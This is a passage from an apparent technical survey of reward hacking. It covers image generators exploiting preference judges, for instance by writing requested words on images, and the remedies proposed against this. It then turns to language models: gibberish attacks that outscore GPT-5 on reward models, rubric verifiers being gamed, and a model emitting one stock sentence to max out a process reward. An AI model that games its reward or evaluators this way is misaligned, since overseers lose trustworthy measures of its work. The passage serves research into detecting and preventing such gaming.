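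Changing the judge's prompt didn't help much. With the standard prompt, writing the instruction on the image raised the score GPT-4.1-mini gave it by 5.8% in the four categories where every manipulation applied. Telling the model to disregard superficial changes reduced the increase to 5.3%, and asking it to reason step by step left it at 6.0%. The effect also appeared when the model chose between two pictures made from the same instruction. In four of the five categories, the first set of pictures had won no more often than the second, but it won more often once the instruction was written on it.

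Hwang and colleagues added the writing themselves, so their experiment shows that the judges have a weakness, but not that a generator would find it. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* provides the closest recent evidence from training. The paper describes training the generator FLUX.2 against a preference judge and a set of yes/no questions, then examining 205 failures. The two recurring problems were garbled or unrequested text and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for a different style. In the printed example, strings of nonsense cover a napkin although the prompt requested no text.

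Nothing suggests that the strings on the napkin name a missing object. FLUX.2 also had this fault to some extent before the training, since its official instructions for rewriting prompts warn that it produces gibberish on signs and labels unless the prompt supplies the words. The audit therefore shows that optimisation can favour unwanted text, but not that the text replaces requested content. The turtles from 2023 remain the best example of such replacement, and there is little evidence on whether generators trained against the newest judges do the same. Newer generators spell much better than Stable Diffusion v1.4, which could make the exploit easier to learn.

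### When the user asks for words

When a prompt asks for writing, a score for correct text measures part of what the user wants. If the prompt is "a shop sign that reads SIX TURTLES", a picture with those words and no turtles may be exactly right. The risk is that the generator neglects everything except the lettering, as in Han and colleagues' experiments, where FlowDPO training on text accuracy lowered the other scores.

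*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* includes a reward of this kind for another generator, Ideogram 4, because further training had damaged its ability to render text. A vision-language model transcribes the writing in the picture without seeing the prompt. Each requested phrase then earns

0.5 · exact + 0.3 · partial + 0.2 · recall

where "exact" records whether the phrase appears word for word, "partial" measures how similar the spelling is, and "recall" is the share of its words that appear anywhere. The reward skips prompts that request no text, so it gives the generator no direct reason to put a caption on six turtles. It doesn't discourage one either.

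Rewards for correct text can also fail when the user wants words in the image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists distorted text that improves a text-recognition score as a form of reward hacking. The text-recognition program accepts lettering that a person would reject.

### What the obvious defences would miss

The simplest defence is to find the writing in a picture and cover it before the judge computes a score. With "sixx ttutttas" covered, the judge would have to rely on the turtles. This works only if the program that finds text detects all the writing that can affect the score. During training, a generator could learn to produce lettering that the program misses, perhaps distorted letters or words formed from branches. The cover may also hide part of an object, or change the score by itself as the black borders did. Covering the text also doesn't improve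 the score's accuracy if the judge can't count turtles.

Covering text also removes words the user requested and leaves other marks in place. When Hwang and colleagues drew boxes around the main objects, GPT-4o's average score in four categories rose from about 1.0 to 1.5, a larger increase than the written instruction produced in the same categories.

Other researchers have tried to make CLIP less sensitive to writing. *Less is More* (2023) removed or blurred text in the training images and built a test in which each picture carries the name of a category that CLIP easily confuses with the right one. *Dyslexify* (2025) does not change the training but suppresses the components responsible for this sensitivity when the model runs, although *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* argues that its method for finding them becomes less reliable in deeper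 models. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* adds a learned prefix to the text that CLIP receives. Pictures optimised with the prefix showed nonsense strings instead of the words of the prompt. A judge that ignores all writing would need a second scorer for prompts that request text.

Asking separate questions about objects and words is more flexible. The developers who trained FLUX.2 do this with a checklist. For a logo, one question is whether the name is visible and another is whether the design contains space-related elements. This scores the two requirements separately, but the same vision-language model answers both questions, and the written word "rocket" might lead it to answer yes to a question about a rocket. Hwang and colleagues tested overall scores, so their results don't show how often this would happen with narrower questions.

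The FLUX.2 developers also added a question about whether the picture is free of garbled, meaningless or needlessly repeated text. If it isn't, the preference judge can no longer raise the picture's score. With the added checks, which also covered photographic style, clean text accounted for 9% of the trained generator's wins over the original, compared with 3% without them. However, a neat caption reading "six turtles" would pass the text check. Even if a caption failed, the picture would keep whatever the caption had added to its checklist score, because the penalty applies only to the preference score. Another question, about unrequested objects and decoration, might catch the caption, but it applies only to prompts that leave little room for additions, about 31% of the training set.

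A developer could combine these defences by asking the judge about objects with the text covered and about requested words with the text visible. For prompts that request no writing, a large drop in score after covering the text would be a useful warning. This check would catch the turtle images if the judge could count, but it would miss a drawn symbol or familiar logo that the judge treats as the object.

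## Which remedies act on which failure

One remedy covers the writing in a picture before the judge scores it. Others restrict how far the generator can move, smooth the judge's score, compare two scores for the same picture, or retrain the judge. They differ most in how they affect errors along the manifold of natural images. The worked example from the second view provides a simple test. People like a colour saturation of s = 1 best, but the judge adds 2s for colour and 10n for faint noise. An optimiser confined to natural images, where n = 0, still settles at s = 2. A remedy that corrected the judge would bring it back to s = 1.

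### Penalising distance from the reference generator

The KL penalty is the most common restriction. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used it when they applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The usual sampler of a flow model is deterministic once it has its starting noise, which gives reinforcement learning little to explore. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and adjust the step so that the overall distribution at each noise level stays the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution, and the KL divergence between the tuned and reference versions of a step has an exact formula:

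KL of one step = (Δt / 2) · [σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ]² · ‖v − v_ref‖²

Here v and v_ref are the directions that the tuned and reference networks give for the same noisy latent, Δt is the length of the step, and σ sets the amount of added noise. The last factor measures only the size of the difference between v and v_ref, so a change that makes the picture more vivid is penalized as much as an equally large change that corrects the number of turtles.

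Under this formula, the penalty for changing v also depends on t. Liu and colleagues set σ to a constant times √(t/(1 − t)), which makes the square of the bracketed factor a constant times (1 − t)/t. The formula therefore penalizes the same change in v 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, near the clean image, as at t = 0.9, where the sample is mostly noise. Samplers settle the layout early and the fine detail late, so this penalty probably restrains grainy textures more than stock compositions or unrequested people.

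Liu and colleagues trained on three different scores, with and without the penalty. DeQA, in the table, predicts image quality.

| Training score | KL penalty | Change in training score | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval (objects) | No | 0.63 to 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval (objects) | Yes | 0.63 to 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
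| OCR (text accuracy) | No | 0.59 to 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| OCR (text accuracy) | Yes | 0.59 to 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 to 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 to 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

With the first two scores, the penalty prevented nearly all the damage and had almost no drawback except longer training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping, contrary to the research that Black and colleagues cited.

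The PickScore runs are more relevant to errors along the manifold. Without the penalty, the held-out scores still rose, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. The penalty preserved variety, but the penalised generator gained almost as much PickScore, so whatever PickScore overrates could have contributed nearly as much to that gain. The held-out scores can't show how much of the gain was real, because they overlap with PickScore, as Liu and colleagues suggest. They also report that reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts.

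### Penalising only suspicious pictures

A uniform penalty slows training and ties the generator to a reference model that may be mediocre. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply it only to pictures whose scores look suspicious. For each picture in a batch, they compute

suspicion = w(training judge) − average of w(auxiliary judges)

where w is the share of the batch that the picture beats according to that judge. The auxiliary judges are the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the training score but only 30% on average on the other two has a suspicion of 0.65. The KL penalty then applies to roughly the 10% of pictures with the highest values.

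This gate can catch some on-manifold exploits that a realism test would miss, because a natural-looking picture can still score high with one judge and low with the others. It fails when the judges share an error. If all of them overrate attractive faces, a pretty portrait might score above 95% of the batch with one judge and above 90% with the others. Its suspicion would be only 0.05, so it would receive no penalty. A uniform penalty would at least limit how common such portraits become.

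He et al. interpret disagreement between judges as a sign that a picture lies outside the range where the judges' scores are reliable. This explanation is too narrow, since HPSv2 and PickScore also disagree about the colour of ordinary pictures. But the gate doesn't depend on it and can work just as well when the disputed picture is natural.

The table compares their method with a uniform penalty. Diversity is the average difference between the visual features of pictures made for the same prompt.

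| Training | OCR run: OCR | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval run: GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Uniform penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached about the same training scores as the runs without a penalty and did much less damage, although its HPSv3 score in the GenEval run stayed below the untrained model's. Part of the gain in diversity comes from a separate rule, which gives more weight to good pictures that look different from the others in their group.

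Moving away from the reference generator can also be a real improvement. After training with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects, a model produced the right number in 38% of tests with ten objects, compared with 1% for the untrained model and 28% for a model trained without a penalty. All these runs used training scores that check objects or text, and a general judge of appeal can supply much of the information those scores miss. It is still unclear how well the gate works when the training score comes from another preference judge.

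He and colleagues also periodically replace the reference generator with the current one. This lets training continue but also lets the tilts accumulate, as described under the second view.

Another change by He and colleagues acts more directly on small errors. They remove the step in which GRPO normally divides each picture's advantage over its group by the spread of the group's scores. With that step, four pictures with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 produce the same training signal as four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the first four differ only in how vivid they are, a tiny bias towards colour determines the whole update. In the OCR run without a penalty, removing the division raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the untrained model's 9.70. In the worked example, it would weaken the push towards s = 2 without changing where the push ends.

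### Sampling from the tilted distribution

A developer can apply the same limit without training by sampling images from the KL-tilted optimum. Kim, Kim and Park (2025) do this with a sampler called DAS in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists DAS among the methods that steer a frozen generator towards a tilted target.

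DAS and several related samplers denoise a population of pictures in parallel. At intervals, they estimate each partly denoised picture's score, make extra copies of those with high weights and drop some of those with low weights. Suppose four candidates are equally probable under the reference generator and have scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are 1, 1, 1 and about 7.4, so the last one should supply about 71% of the copies, whereas a program that maximised the score would keep only that one.

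Careful sampling addresses the problem Dandapanthula and Boffi describe, in which a crude approximation pushes the pictures past the intended optimum. But if the vivid picture's two extra points are a bonus for colour, 71% of the copies will come from that picture even with a perfect sampler.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) objects that methods usually work on pixels or latents, where meaningless noise can raise the score. This applies both to methods that sample from the tilted distribution and to those that search for its most probable picture. The paper's method instead adjusts the null-text embedding, the vector that represents an empty prompt in classifier-free guidance. Changes to this embedding affect the picture through the channel that normally carries a prompt's meaning, which should exclude much of the noise.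 However, that channel can also carry "vivid colours" or "a cheerful face", so the method offers little protection against judges that overrate them.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* derives a reward by comparing a weaker generator before and after training, then uses it to steer a stronger one. Developers therefore don't have to repeat the training for each new model. But the stronger generator may reproduce the mistakes of the judge used in that training, along with its useful preferences. If the trained generator had reached the KL-tilted optimum, the comparison would recover the judge's score up to a constant for each prompt.

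### Stopping at what ordinary pictures achieve

Ba and colleagues limit the optimiser by setting a target score for each prompt. They argue that some subjects allow higher scores than others, so a single target pushes the generator to score higher on some prompts than a good picture of the subject would. In their offline method, the generator first makes a set of pictures for each prompt. Training then moves it towards the scores of the pictures that no other picture in the set matches or beats on every judge.

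These targets stay close to ordinary pictures, which should prevent the most extreme exploits. But a picture can enter the target set because one judge overrates it. Like ThermoDPO's anchor, the method keeps the generator near pictures the judges preferred, whatever the reason.

When training begins to produce visible damage, a GPT-4o-based program removes the judge responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Ba and colleagues expect this to happen mainly with weak judges, which predict human choices poorly. In their test, CLIP score predicted 60.3% of choices and HPS 72.9%, while two newer judges, ICT and HP, predicted 87.6% and 88.5%. Higher accuracy doesn't address the third view's complaint, because a judge could predict its raters perfectly and still score a polished image above the murky one the prompt explicitly requested.

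### Smoothing the judge

The remedies so far accept the judge's score as it is. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, change its shape during training. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack. Kawar and colleagues hardened their classifier by retraining it, but Kim and Sim consider this impractical for a preference judge because it would need a larger model and more labelled data. They keep the judge and replace its score with

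smoothed score of x = lowest score of any image within distance ρ of x

An exact search for the lowest score would be slow, so the program takes a single step downhill. If g is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, the step is

δ = −ρ · g / ‖g‖

A second perturbation applies to the generator's weights. The program moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the score, generates a picture with the altered weights, and adds δ to that picture. It computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and picture, and uses it to update the original weights. In effect, this favours score gains that remain after small changes to both the picture and the generator.

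To see what smoothing removes, take the worked example with n = 0, where the score is 3 − (s − 2)². Add a one-point spike that covers a range of s only 0.02 wide, and smooth over a distance of 0.1. Every point on the spike has a neighbour just outside it with a lower score, so the spike practically disappears. The broad hump becomes

3 − (|s − 2| + 0.1)²

and its highest point is still at s = 2. The judge's broad preference for vivid colour survives, and so does the optimiser's mistake.

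Smoothing also leaves the noise term 10n in place, because the term rises at the same rate everywhere and smoothing only subtracts a constant from it. Smoothing therefore acts on narrow peaks and steep patches, whether or not the image looks natural. It helps against adversarial noise only if the score is steeper or more uneven around noisy images than around good ones. That is plausible for real judges, but it doesn't follow from the noise being off the manifold.

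The perturbations are also very small. Kim and Sim found that ρ = 0.01 worked best for both. Taken literally, a change of total length 0.01 spread over the 786,432 values of a 512 by 512 image alters each value by about 0.00001 on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is about 0.004, so the image perturbation is far too small to turn a garish picture into a muted one. Perturbing the generator's weights can change the picture more visibly, but a generator that has learned to make everything vivid will probably still do so after a slight shift.

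Kim and Sim tracked Stable Diffusion v1.5 while they trained it on HPSv2. As the HPSv2 score became steeper around the generated images, the held-out PickScore and ImageReward scores tended to fall (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). Steepness and held-out scores both change during training, so these correlations don't show that steepness caused the decline.

The training results are stronger evidence. AlignProp, a method that backpropagates the score through the sampler, raised HPSv2.1 from 23.57 to 24.93 on one set of prompts but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. When smoothing was added to AlignProp, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore 21.53, and ImageReward rose from 0.032 to 0.528. Gains on newer generators were smaller. With Stable Diffusion 3 and another training method, ReFL, PickScore was 22.40 before training, 22.37 after ordinary training and 22.41 with smoothing.

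The AlignProp result suggests that narrow exploits had been limiting image quality. With smoothing, the generator's score from the judge used in training rose about six times as much. If that judge has a broad bias, the images may now shift further toward it, and held-out judges that share the bias won't detect the problem. Kim and Sim also collected preferences from 17 people, but they say the study was too small for firm conclusions.

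### Comparing two scores for the same picture

A colour bias might cancel if the judge scored the same picture twice and training used the difference. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, build a method on this idea, called SRPO. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed areas. To counter such biases, they put contrasting control words in front of the prompt, one naming a quality they want and the other a quality they don't want:

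training score = R(x, wanted words + prompt) − R(x, unwanted words + prompt)

Judges built on CLIP score an image against a text by taking the dot product of the image features, f(x), and the text features, C. The difference between an image's scores for two texts is f(x) · (C₁ − C₂), so anything the two texts contribute equally cancels. Suppose the texts are "Realistic photo" and "CG render", and the judge adds 0.4 to any reddish picture's score under both. The scores below are invented.

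| Picture | "Realistic photo" | "CG render" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The reddish picture scores higher on the ordinary score, but the plain one scores higher on the difference. In the worked example, the bonus of 2s and the 10n would cancel in the same way if each were equal under both sets of words. This is the first remedy here that can remove an error along the manifold even if no one has identified it.

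The subtraction also removes merits that the two scores share. If people's dislike of extreme saturation contributed −(s − 1)² to both scores, that term would disappear along with the bonus. Credit for drawing the requested objects could also partly cancel, since both texts contain the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that weights the two text features as k · C₁ + (1 − k) · C₂. Because the weights add up to one, this variant keeps what the scores share, including any shared bias, and multiplies their difference by k.

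Subtraction doesn't cancel biases that depend on the control words. Photographs often have blurred backgrounds, so a judge might add 0.4 for blur under "Realistic photo" and only 0.1 under "CG render". The remaining 0.3 would push the generator towards blur. Subtraction also can't reveal errors that the judge overlooks under both sets of words, such as a missing fly.

Control also depends on how well the judge has learned the control words. Shen and colleagues found that words common in the judge's training data, such as "painting", gave better control than rare ones. "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts.

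SRPO was tested by training FLUX.1 Dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. In the table, Direct-Align is the same training procedure with the ordinary score, and DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO for image generators. The last three columns show the percentage of pictures that human annotators rated excellent.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
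| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO and Direct-Align raised the judge's score but lowered all three human ratings, while SRPO left the judge's score unchanged and greatly improved the ratings. SRPO and Direct-Align used the same judge and differed only in how they used its score. Most of the judge's biases must therefore have remained under SRPO, but it rewarded the generator less for exploiting them.

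The developers chose realism as the goal, trained the annotators, and had them rate realism. The result therefore shows that contrasting words can redirect a generator towards a chosen quality, but not that they give other users what they asked for. The 500 prompts were split equally among four categories, only one of which was photography. The annotators also rated how well each picture matched its prompt, which would show whether the push for realism hurt the other categories, but the main results omit that rating. The GenEval score fell only slightly.

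Shen and colleagues also varied which part of the sampling run they trained. When they trained on only the last quarter of the noise levels, annotators more often marked the results as too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail. The KL penalty in *Flow-GRPO* is heaviest at that end of the run, which may partly explain why it works as well as it does.

### Retraining the judge

A developer who knows which error to remove can add a scorer such as ArtifactReward for visible faults, or subtract the predicted effect of attractiveness from the reward. *HPSv3++* (2026) tries to improve the whole reward model. It collects new human comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator than those used for most older datasets. Annotators judged prompt fit and aesthetic quality separately.

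Two choices in collecting preference data could reduce the judge's errors along the manifold of natural-looking images. When all the pictures for a prompt come from one generator, the judge can't learn to treat colour as a sign of the better generator, as HPSv2 may have done. Separate labels for looks and prompt-following also record cases where the prettier picture follows the prompt less well.

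The developers then filtered the labels in a way that may undo some of this benefit. They discarded a human choice whenever HPSv3 and a vision-language model both ranked the other image higher, which cut the labels by 31%, from about 309,000 to 212,000. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes, but the filter would also remove any choice of a plain or murky picture over a polished one that both models ranked higher. HPSv3's rankings therefore helped determine the new judge's training data. The test pairs went through the same filter, so the reported accuracy of 88.1% on fit to the prompt and 79.1% on aesthetics is hard to interpret.

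A second training stage uses pictures without human labels, from several generators at different points in their training. It rewards the judge for spreading out its scores among pictures for the same prompt, especially for stronger generators and later in training. The developers had noticed that a judge usually spreads its scores more widely on familiar kinds of pictures. But a wide spread doesn't make the scores correct, since doubling a bonus for colour would also widen it. The developers continued to train on the aesthetic labels during this stage to keep the judge close to human preferences. The finished judge still gives each picture a single score, which trades off prompt-following against looks.

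The developers trained two copies of Qwen-Image with Flow-GRPO, one on HPSv3 and one on HPSv3++, with otherwise identical settings. Twelve annotators compared the results for 100 prompts and chose the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. Even if we treat only the prompts as independent samples, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so chance can't explain the result.

The vote can't reveal a bias that the voters share with the judge. If both favour attractive faces, a generator that makes prettier faces will gain points from the judge and votes from the annotators. In Bradley–Terry terms, a win rate of 77.5% is a lead of about 1.24. In Mannering and colleagues' simulation, a large difference in attractiveness came with a lead of 124 Elo points, or about 0.71 on the same scale. This comparison shows that a shared bias can be large enough to matter in such a vote. It doesn't show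 how much of the 1.24 came from attractiveness, because they selected those faces for contrast and most of the 100 prompts may not involve faces.

The result is harder to interpret because annotators judged prompt match and overall visual quality in a single question, so an attractive image with a missing object could still win. GenEval might have helped to separate prompt match from visual quality, but the paper reports its clearer gains for FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion XL. It describes the performance of Qwen-Image, the generator used in the vote, as competitive with HPSv3++, with stronger improvements during training.

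### An experiment that would separate the views

The three views lead to different predictions for a test that changes only the judge and keeps the pictures equally realistic and equally far from the reference generator. In this test, people would rate fit to the prompt and overall appeal separately.

Best-of-n selection is an easy way to start, and it leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes 50 pictures for each prompt, and each of several judges picks the one it rates highest from the same 50. If ties are rare, the KL divergence from the original generator is about 2.93 for every judge, because it depends on n and not on the judge's preferences. Some judges might still pick pictures with more broken limbs than other judges do, so separate raters should check realism, and the analysis should compare only pictures they find equally realistic.

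If departure from natural images is the main cause of reward hacking, these selected pictures should be at least as good as random ones, whichever judge picked them. If each judge makes its own errors on natural images, the selected pictures should still be worse than random ones, in ways that depend on the judge, perhaps with more vivid colour under HPSv2 and duller colour under PickScore. If the raters' taste is the cause, all preference judges should pick pictures that are more appealing but fit the prompt less well when it asks for something unpopular, such as dim light or a plain face. The prompts should therefore include both ordinary and unpopular requests.

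Questions about fit should be as factual as possible, such as whether the picture contains a fly or how many turtles it shows. Mannering and colleagues' participants favoured attractive faces even when asked about fidelity, so a general rating could bring back the bias the experiment is meant to isolate. Choosing the best of 50 is also only mild optimisation, so a second stage would train a generator on each judge and adjust β until all the generators had moved equally far. That stage would take more compute and be harder to measure.

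No published study combines all these features. The *HPSv3++* vote changes only the judge, but it merges the two questions and doesn't match the generators' distance from their starting point. Shen and colleagues ran SRPO with CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1, and annotators in their main study rated several qualities separately, but they compared the three judges mainly through sample pictures. *Follow-Your-Preference* comes closest in its selection step, where nine judges chose from the same kind of candidate set. It then trained generators on those choices without matching how far they moved from their starting point, and it relied mostly on GPT-4 for the ratings.

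## The same limit in reward models for language

Developers train chatbots much as they train image generators, with a reward model learned from people's choices and usually a KL penalty. Fluent text is the counterpart of a natural-looking image. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty is meant to preserve the model's command of language. If the analogy holds, high-scoring gibberish is an off-manifold exploit, while needless length, a confident tone and flattery are on-manifold exploits, because people often write that way.

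As with images, staying near the reference model also preserves its faults. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and a perfectly accurate reward, the tuned model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. If the developer exaggerates the rewards to 0 and 3, the share falls to 31%. However, if a reward model scored the wrong answer higher, exaggerating its rewards would make that answer more common.

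### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, looked for text that no reader would accept but a judge would score highly. In their attack, one language model writes an answer, a fixed rule changes its tokens (words or pieces of words) into different ones, and the judge scores the resulting text. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacking model to raise that score. The attack uses no gradients from the judge and no KL penalty.

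The researchers tried two rules. One shuffles the whole vocabulary at random, and the other keeps the token numbers but looks them up in a different model's vocabulary, where they stand for different text. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight answers to each. Both target judges came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

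| Answers | Llama-based judge: mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based judge: mean score | Scored above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama-based judge gave GPT-5's story a score of 30.63 and gave a higher score, 43.75, to a string of programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages.

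Random tokens and the shuffled text before training both scored badly, so the judges don't reward gibberish in general. The shuffled text averaged −18.15 from the Llama-based judge. Training produced rare sequences that the judge overrates, as the first view would predict for inputs far from the judge's training data. Some of these sequences score highly only when they are long. Answers made with another model's vocabulary averaged about 7 when cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 at 2,048.

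Ordinary training is much less likely to end up there, because it starts from fluent text and usually penalises departure from it. Suppose the reference model gave each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one in 1,000. Always producing that string would incur a KL penalty of about 14,000β and score 26 points above GPT-5's average. That gain would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.002. But if the reference model already opens one answer in 20 with a compliment, opening every answer that way incurs a penalty of only about 3β.

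This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that most known reward hacking uses meaningful text, such as overlong answers, flattery and wording that sounds more correct than it is. They cite exceptions, including hand-made gibberish that disrupted the templates used for automatic evaluation.

### Fluent answers that got worse

A study from the data company Scale AI shows how readable answers can gain reward while losing quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should contain or avoid. A second model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The runs used the same settings except for the verifier, which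 was either the weaker GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

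The most important comparison was between the panel's judgments with and without the rubric. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judge models judged overall quality without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

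The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they trained only once per configuration. They compared panel members with human experts only on individual criteria, so it is less certain that people would share the panel's overall preference for the untrained model.

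In mathematics, rewards can be checked against correct answers without relying on another judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. The reward came from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. With Skywork's process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The language model's small size may explain the low accuracy, but it doesn't explain the high reward.

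To find out what had earned the higher reward, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the untrained model's solutions scored 0.246. Wording accounted for about 43% of the gain over the untrained model. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rewording usually changed the scores of two larger judges by less than 0.1. An audit of ordinary text may therefore miss a weakness that training later exploits, although the comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different judges.

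A process reward model from the Qwen series failed differently. It penalises wrong steps, and the language model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence is fluent and contains no mistake to penalise, so the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

### Why almost any proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. For a chatbot, a policy gives the probability of each answer to each prompt. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy score of policy π and J₂(π) its expected true value. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

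J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The rewards are unhackable if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which moving from π to π′ raises the score and lowers the true value.

This condition is very hard to satisfy when policies can act at random. Suppose a robot earns one point of true value for each room it cleans out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, the proxy is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth too little to reverse any ranking. But a robot that has a 10% chance each day of cleaning the attic, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a higher average proxy score than one that cleans only the kitchen every day (0.1 against 0), and a lower average true value (0.1 against 1).

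Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, so readers often see the result stated as "one of them must be constant".

The proof is short if a policy can choose randomly between two plans at the start. If neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any policy π has the same proxy score as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same true value as the mixture at some λ = β (here just a probability). If α were smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher proxy score than π and a lower true value, so the pair would be hackable.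 The same argument rules out α larger than β. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies in the same order.

A judge can therefore be hackable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the judge scores them 0, 9 and 10. A model that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 5 on both scales. If it switches to always giving the middle answer, its score rises to 9 and its true value falls to 1.

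The theorem proves that a harmful step exists, but it gives no minimum size for that step and doesn't show that training will take it. In the same example, if training keeps raising the score, the model ends up always giving the third answer, which is the best. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Modest optimisation can also be provably safe, as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for correlated proxies shows. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that some errors help. For example, if a judge scores mediocre answers too low, training may move past them faster.

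### How far optimisation helps

How much harm occurs in practice is an empirical question. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements for language. Because human labels are expensive, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters define the true value. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. Then they optimised against the small judges and tracked the large one's score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true value followed

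best-of-n selection: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

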